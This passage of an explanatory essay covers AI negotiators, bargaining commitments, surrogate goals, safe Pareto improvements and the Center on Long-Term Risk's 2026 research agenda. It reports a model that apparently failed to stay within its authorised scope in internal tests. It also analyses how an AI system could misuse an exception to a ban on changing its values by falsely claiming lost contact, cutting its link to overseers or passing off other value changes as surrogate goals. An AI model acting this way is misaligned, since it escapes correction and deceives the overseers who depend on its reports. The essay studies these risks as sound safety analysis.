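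Even a well-designed contract fails if the AI negotiator doesn't follow its instructions. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The tests were not about bargaining, and OpenAI found the problem before release, but they are evidence that even a leading developer can't yet assume that a capable model will obey. A counterpart has even less reason to assume this, since it usually can't run such tests. Separate software that blocks forbidden deals reduces the problem if the negotiator can't bypass it.

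The developer may also change its mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

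This was a safety policy, and Anthropic changed it openly, which is less harmful than quietly overruling a negotiator. The pressure behind the change could still affect a fairness commitment. Pausing alone hurts a company more if its rivals continue. Similarly, a company whose negotiators ask for 50 may lose customers to one whose negotiators demand 80 and often get it. The company could respond by rewriting its voluntary policy, so a counterpart has to rely on the company's reputation or on a penalty that outsiders control.

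A developer could state in advance when its commitment will lapse, for instance if most rivals abandon theirs. Counterparts would then know what to expect, and the developer would have less reason to break its commitment under pressure. But if the developer alone decides whether the condition has been met, the exception may be as easy to abuse as a right to cancel.

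## Committing now or keeping the option open

A developer has a reason to bind its AI negotiators to a fair bargaining policy early, because a counterpart may bind itself first. It also has a reason to wait if it doubts that it can keep the commitment, or if committing early would rule out a better commitment later.

### The case for binding early

In the previous section, A's commitment to insist on 50 units was worth 30 units to A, but only if B saw and believed it before choosing. If B has already bound itself to demand 80, A can't use anything it learned by waiting. Torges's argument about ignorance is another reason to act early, since developers find it easier to agree on a standard before they know whom it will favour.

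SPIs can come too late as well. DiGiovanni notes that even if nobody rules an SPI out, the parties may not adopt it before a conflict breaks out. He also says it may be harder to give parties a reason to join an SPI when one of them has already committed. If so, a developer could lose its chance at an SPI simply by moving second.

### The case for waiting

The theory of these commitments is young, and researchers are still finding mistakes in it. A developer that had permanently installed DiGiovanni and colleagues' 2024 renegotiation program, for example, would now be stuck with the flaw Finnveden noticed in it.

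As a rough calculation, suppose that if A waits, B binds itself to 80 first with probability q, and A then has to settle for 20. Otherwise A gets 50, so waiting is worth 50 − 30q. If A binds itself to 50 now, this is a mistake with probability m, for instance because B has already made a higher demand that A doesn't know about. A then gets nothing and loses c units in the conflict, so binding now is worth 50 − m(50 + c). Binding now is better if m is below 30q/(50 + c).

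| Extra loss in a conflict (c) | Highest acceptable chance of a mistake if q is 20% | Highest acceptable chance if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 30% |
| 250 | 2% | 5% |
| 2,950 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Early binding looks reasonable in ordinary commerce, where both sides lose little more than the deal if negotiation fails. It is much harder to justify when a clash could ruin both sides, unless letting the other side commit first would be ruinous too. If A would lose 300 units instead of 30 from B's early commitment, the figures in the last two rows rise tenfold.

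A can't get the benefits of both policies by promising to drop its demand if the two sides clash, because B would then demand more. But A can fix its demand and still leave open what happens if talks fail. An early commitment does the most damage when it fixes that outcome too.

### Two kinds of lock-out

An early decision can rule out an SPI in two ways. In what DiGiovanni calls implementation lock-out, an AI system can no longer carry out the SPI. In incentive lock-out, every party could still carry it out, but at least one no longer has a reason to agree.

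Suppose A deploys a negotiator that must demand 60 units and fight if B refuses, and nobody can amend its instructions. If B later proposes to settle any clash by a simulated war, A's negotiator can't accept, which is called implementation lock-out. In incentive lock-out, A's negotiator is free to accept, but A raised its demand from 50 to 60 because it expected an SPI to make conflict less damaging. B may refuse to join SPIs with anyone who does this, so that nobody gains by raising their demands.

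A developer can look for implementation lock-out in its own rules and code. Incentive lock-out is harder to notice because it depends on what counterparts believe about the developer's reasons.

Early choices may also influence later systems without binding them. DiGiovanni cites work suggesting that attitudes to decision theory aren't corrected automatically as systems become more capable. Two systems that both reason well could start with different views about how to choose and keep them. If an early system's attitude gave it little reason to use SPIs, its successors might inherit that attitude.

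### A ban on changing values

DiGiovanni illustrates implementation lock-out with a rule that many people would consider sensible. To prevent misalignment, some developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule usually leaves surrogate goals available, because the system can ask for permission to adopt one. But if a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody could give permission, and the system would face any later threats without a surrogate goal.

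Planning for negotiations after human extinction fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, because such suffering could occur without any humans. A less extreme version of the problem could arise if a system lost contact with its overseers during a crisis.

DiGiovanni proposes an exception that would let the system change its values without approval if the change is to adopt a surrogate goal and the system cannot possibly consult a human. He says this would preserve the option with minimal risk of misalignment.

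That estimate may be too optimistic, because the system would judge both conditions itself at a time when nobody could check. A misaligned system could describe any change as a surrogate goal. It could also claim to have lost contact, or cut the connection to make the claim true. Even an aligned system might mistake a temporary loss of contact for a permanent one, or choose a surrogate goal that interfered with its other work.

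But a system willing to lie about these conditions might also break a ban with no exceptions. The exception mainly adds risk with systems that follow the wording of their rules but look for ways around them. It could also weaken the ban if training on exceptions taught a system that it may sometimes decide for itself when to change its values. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which is a reason to take both possibilities seriously.

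The exception is useful only if the system loses all human contact, still faces threats, and can make a surrogate goal believable to whoever is threatening it. Suppose this rare combination has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, and that misuse of the exception would be as bad as the conflict it could prevent. The exception is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of misuse by less than 1 in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misuses it less often than that, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent trials without any misuse. The system would also have to behave in the trials as it would if it were really alone.

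Overseers could reduce the danger by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance. This would satisfy the original ban, and the system would only have to judge whether it had lost contact. The overseers could also specify how long it must wait and which channels to try first.

Another option is to leave the system's values alone and only instruct it to treat surrogate threats like default threats. A ban on changing values would still allow this if it were clearly worded to exclude rules for answering threats. But a system that merely follows the policy loses nothing it cares about when someone carries out a surrogate threat, which matters if the system also decides how hard to bargain.

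### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

Oesterheld's advice to adopt a surrogate goal before any other bargaining commitment depends on who cares whether threats are carried out. As DiGiovanni explains, an agent that already has the goal cares if someone carries out a surrogate threat, so it won't want to inflate its demands. Someone who sets the demands before the goal is adopted has no such concern and can make tougher ones.

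Bob and Alice's dispute shows what can go wrong. Bob loses $300 when his agent gives in and $1,000 when Alice runs the adverts. As before, the agent gives in to six threats out of ten, and Alice carries out one of the other four. Suppose the six are the most serious threats, and Alice would have carried out three of them if the agent had refused. If the agent refused every threat, she would then carry out four in ten.

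| Agent's policy | Bob's average loss if Alice threatens his business | Bob's average loss if Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to six threats in ten | $280 | $180 |
| Refuses every threat | $400 | $0 |

If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal first and then lets it choose a policy, the agent treats the burning of $100 as a loss of $1,000. It therefore compares $280 with $400 whichever threat Alice makes, and still gives in to six out of ten threats. Alice gains as much as before, and Bob saves $100 per threat.

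If Bob chooses the policy himself, knowing that the agent will have a surrogate goal, he compares losing $180 with losing nothing and tells the agent to refuse every threat. Alice then loses $40 per threat on average, whichever kind she makes. She may give up, which would suit Bob. But if she wants to change his mind, she will threaten his business rather than the surrogate goal, because he doesn't care whether she burns her money. Bob then loses $400 per threat, which is $120 more than if he had never heard of surrogate goals.

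Bob could avoid this by choosing the policy he would have chosen without a surrogate goal. Foreknowledge independence requires this, but Alice can't see what Bob expected when he chose. If the surrogate goal came first and the agent made all the later decisions, she would only have to verify the goal and the delegation. The order of the two steps can therefore be evidence that Bob hasn't inflated his demands.

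DiGiovanni says only that surrogate goals "arguably" have to come first. The case for this order is stronger if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, and he has not settled whether they would. They might accept participation independence instead. A policy Bob chose earlier could meet that condition even if he chose it with the surrogate goal in mind.

If the order matters, a developer should decide about surrogate goals before it trains a fixed demand or a refusal rule into its negotiator. It would also have to leave some later bargaining decisions to the negotiator. A developer that saw its negotiator making concessions to stop people from burning their own money would be tempted to overrule it, and counterparts would expect this. One question DiGiovanni wants to answer is which decisions the developer must hand over.

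Rather than install surrogate goals immediately, a developer could postpone its other bargaining commitments until it knows more about them. The only experiments on surrogate goals did not test whether threateners would switch targets. Waiting would still let the developer install surrogate goals before making its other commitments, but it would remain exposed to counterparts that bind themselves in the meantime.

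### The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda

In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk said its aim that year was to develop ways of getting AI systems to use SPIs to prevent catastrophic conflict. In February 2026, it held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make this more likely. The Center reports that outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that look for unambiguously bad behaviour.

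The agenda that followed in April focuses on keeping SPIs available. DiGiovanni, its author, considers this a less controversial request than asking companies to prioritize SPIs. He accepts that AI systems will probably use SPIs without the Center's help. But he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because people or early systems may lock SPIs out by mistake, and general progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

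The value of the work therefore depends on a small change in the probability of a very large loss. If it raised the chance that AI systems avoid a catastrophic conflict from 90 to 91 per cent, the benefit could be enormous, but an unintended effect that lowered that chance by one percentage point would cancel the benefit.

### Tests for harmful commitments

The first part of the agenda is a set of tests for language models, some of which test behavior. A model fails these if it recommends or makes a commitment that unwisely rules out an SPI, even when the user has asked for one. It also fails if it doesn't suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable.

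Other tests examine how a model thinks. Researchers give it material that defines SPIs, then ask it whether particular arrangements qualify. They check whether it rejects an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives, and whether it treats disputed questions in the theory as settled. They also check whether it investigates its alternatives before making a high-stakes commitment when it has enough time and suitable tools.

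DiGiovanni plans to start testing with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. More realistic tests could use existing simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players also gain by looking after their own populations. He also wants to test whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs, improve its behaviour.

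Deciding what counts as a failure can be difficult. Suppose a user asks a model to write instructions telling a negotiator to refuse anything below 50 units. This commitment can protect the user from a counterpart that would otherwise demand 80, so a test that penalised every firm commitment would also penalise good advice. The model would fail more clearly if it made the instructions impossible to amend and required the negotiator to start a damaging conflict, without mentioning any alternative. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, a guide to running the tests, DiGiovanni (2026) gives his provisional view of which failures are unambiguous.

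The evidence so far is limited. The Center has posted a brief report on its first tests, but the agenda's assessment of current models is anecdotal. DiGiovanni and his colleagues found the models useful for some tasks but mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If the tests are uninformative, the Center would put more effort into the other parts of the agenda.

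A lack of people has also slowed progress. In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk said its capacity for this work was very limited, and only one of its eight summer fellows was working on SPIs. It planned a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find people to hire.

### The case to AI companies

The Center also plans to write an explanation for the technical staff who make training and deployment decisions. It would cover what SPIs are, what mistakes current models make, and which common practices could cause lock-out. It would also include historical precedents such as counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. DiGiovanni intends to discuss where such comparisons fail.

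DiGiovanni wants companies to preserve the option of using SPIs where this is cheap, and is not asking for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. Companies could put good material about SPIs into training data, or provide a checklist of warning signs for people and AI systems to consult before making a commitment. A checklist might have caught the problem with the ban on changing values, but it would do little to slow a commitment race. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may be the wrong tool if most of the risk comes from such races, or if making people and AI systems more aware of SPIs would be enough.

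### How the work could backfire

DiGiovanni warns that measures against lock-out could have large and harmful side effects. This is one reason he focuses on narrow mistakes and does not try to change how models bargain in general. A model that has learned to distrust early commitments might also delay adopting a surrogate goal until it was too late. If training taught models to expect SPIs in every conflict, they might make bolder demands against counterparts that don't use SPIs.

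The Center is building a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, to measure how well AI systems can do research on SPIs. Companies could train on such a benchmark to improve their models' general conceptual reasoning, which could have dangerous uses. For now, the Center plans to use it only internally.

The benchmark is meant to help the Center decide which research it can safely delegate to AI systems. DiGiovanni is not very worried that a misaligned system would sabotage this research, because SPIs benefit every party and such a system would have no clear reason to prevent them. But because of the SPI selection problem, a misaligned system could do honest work on whether SPIs are possible and still favour the ones that would give it the largest share of the gains.
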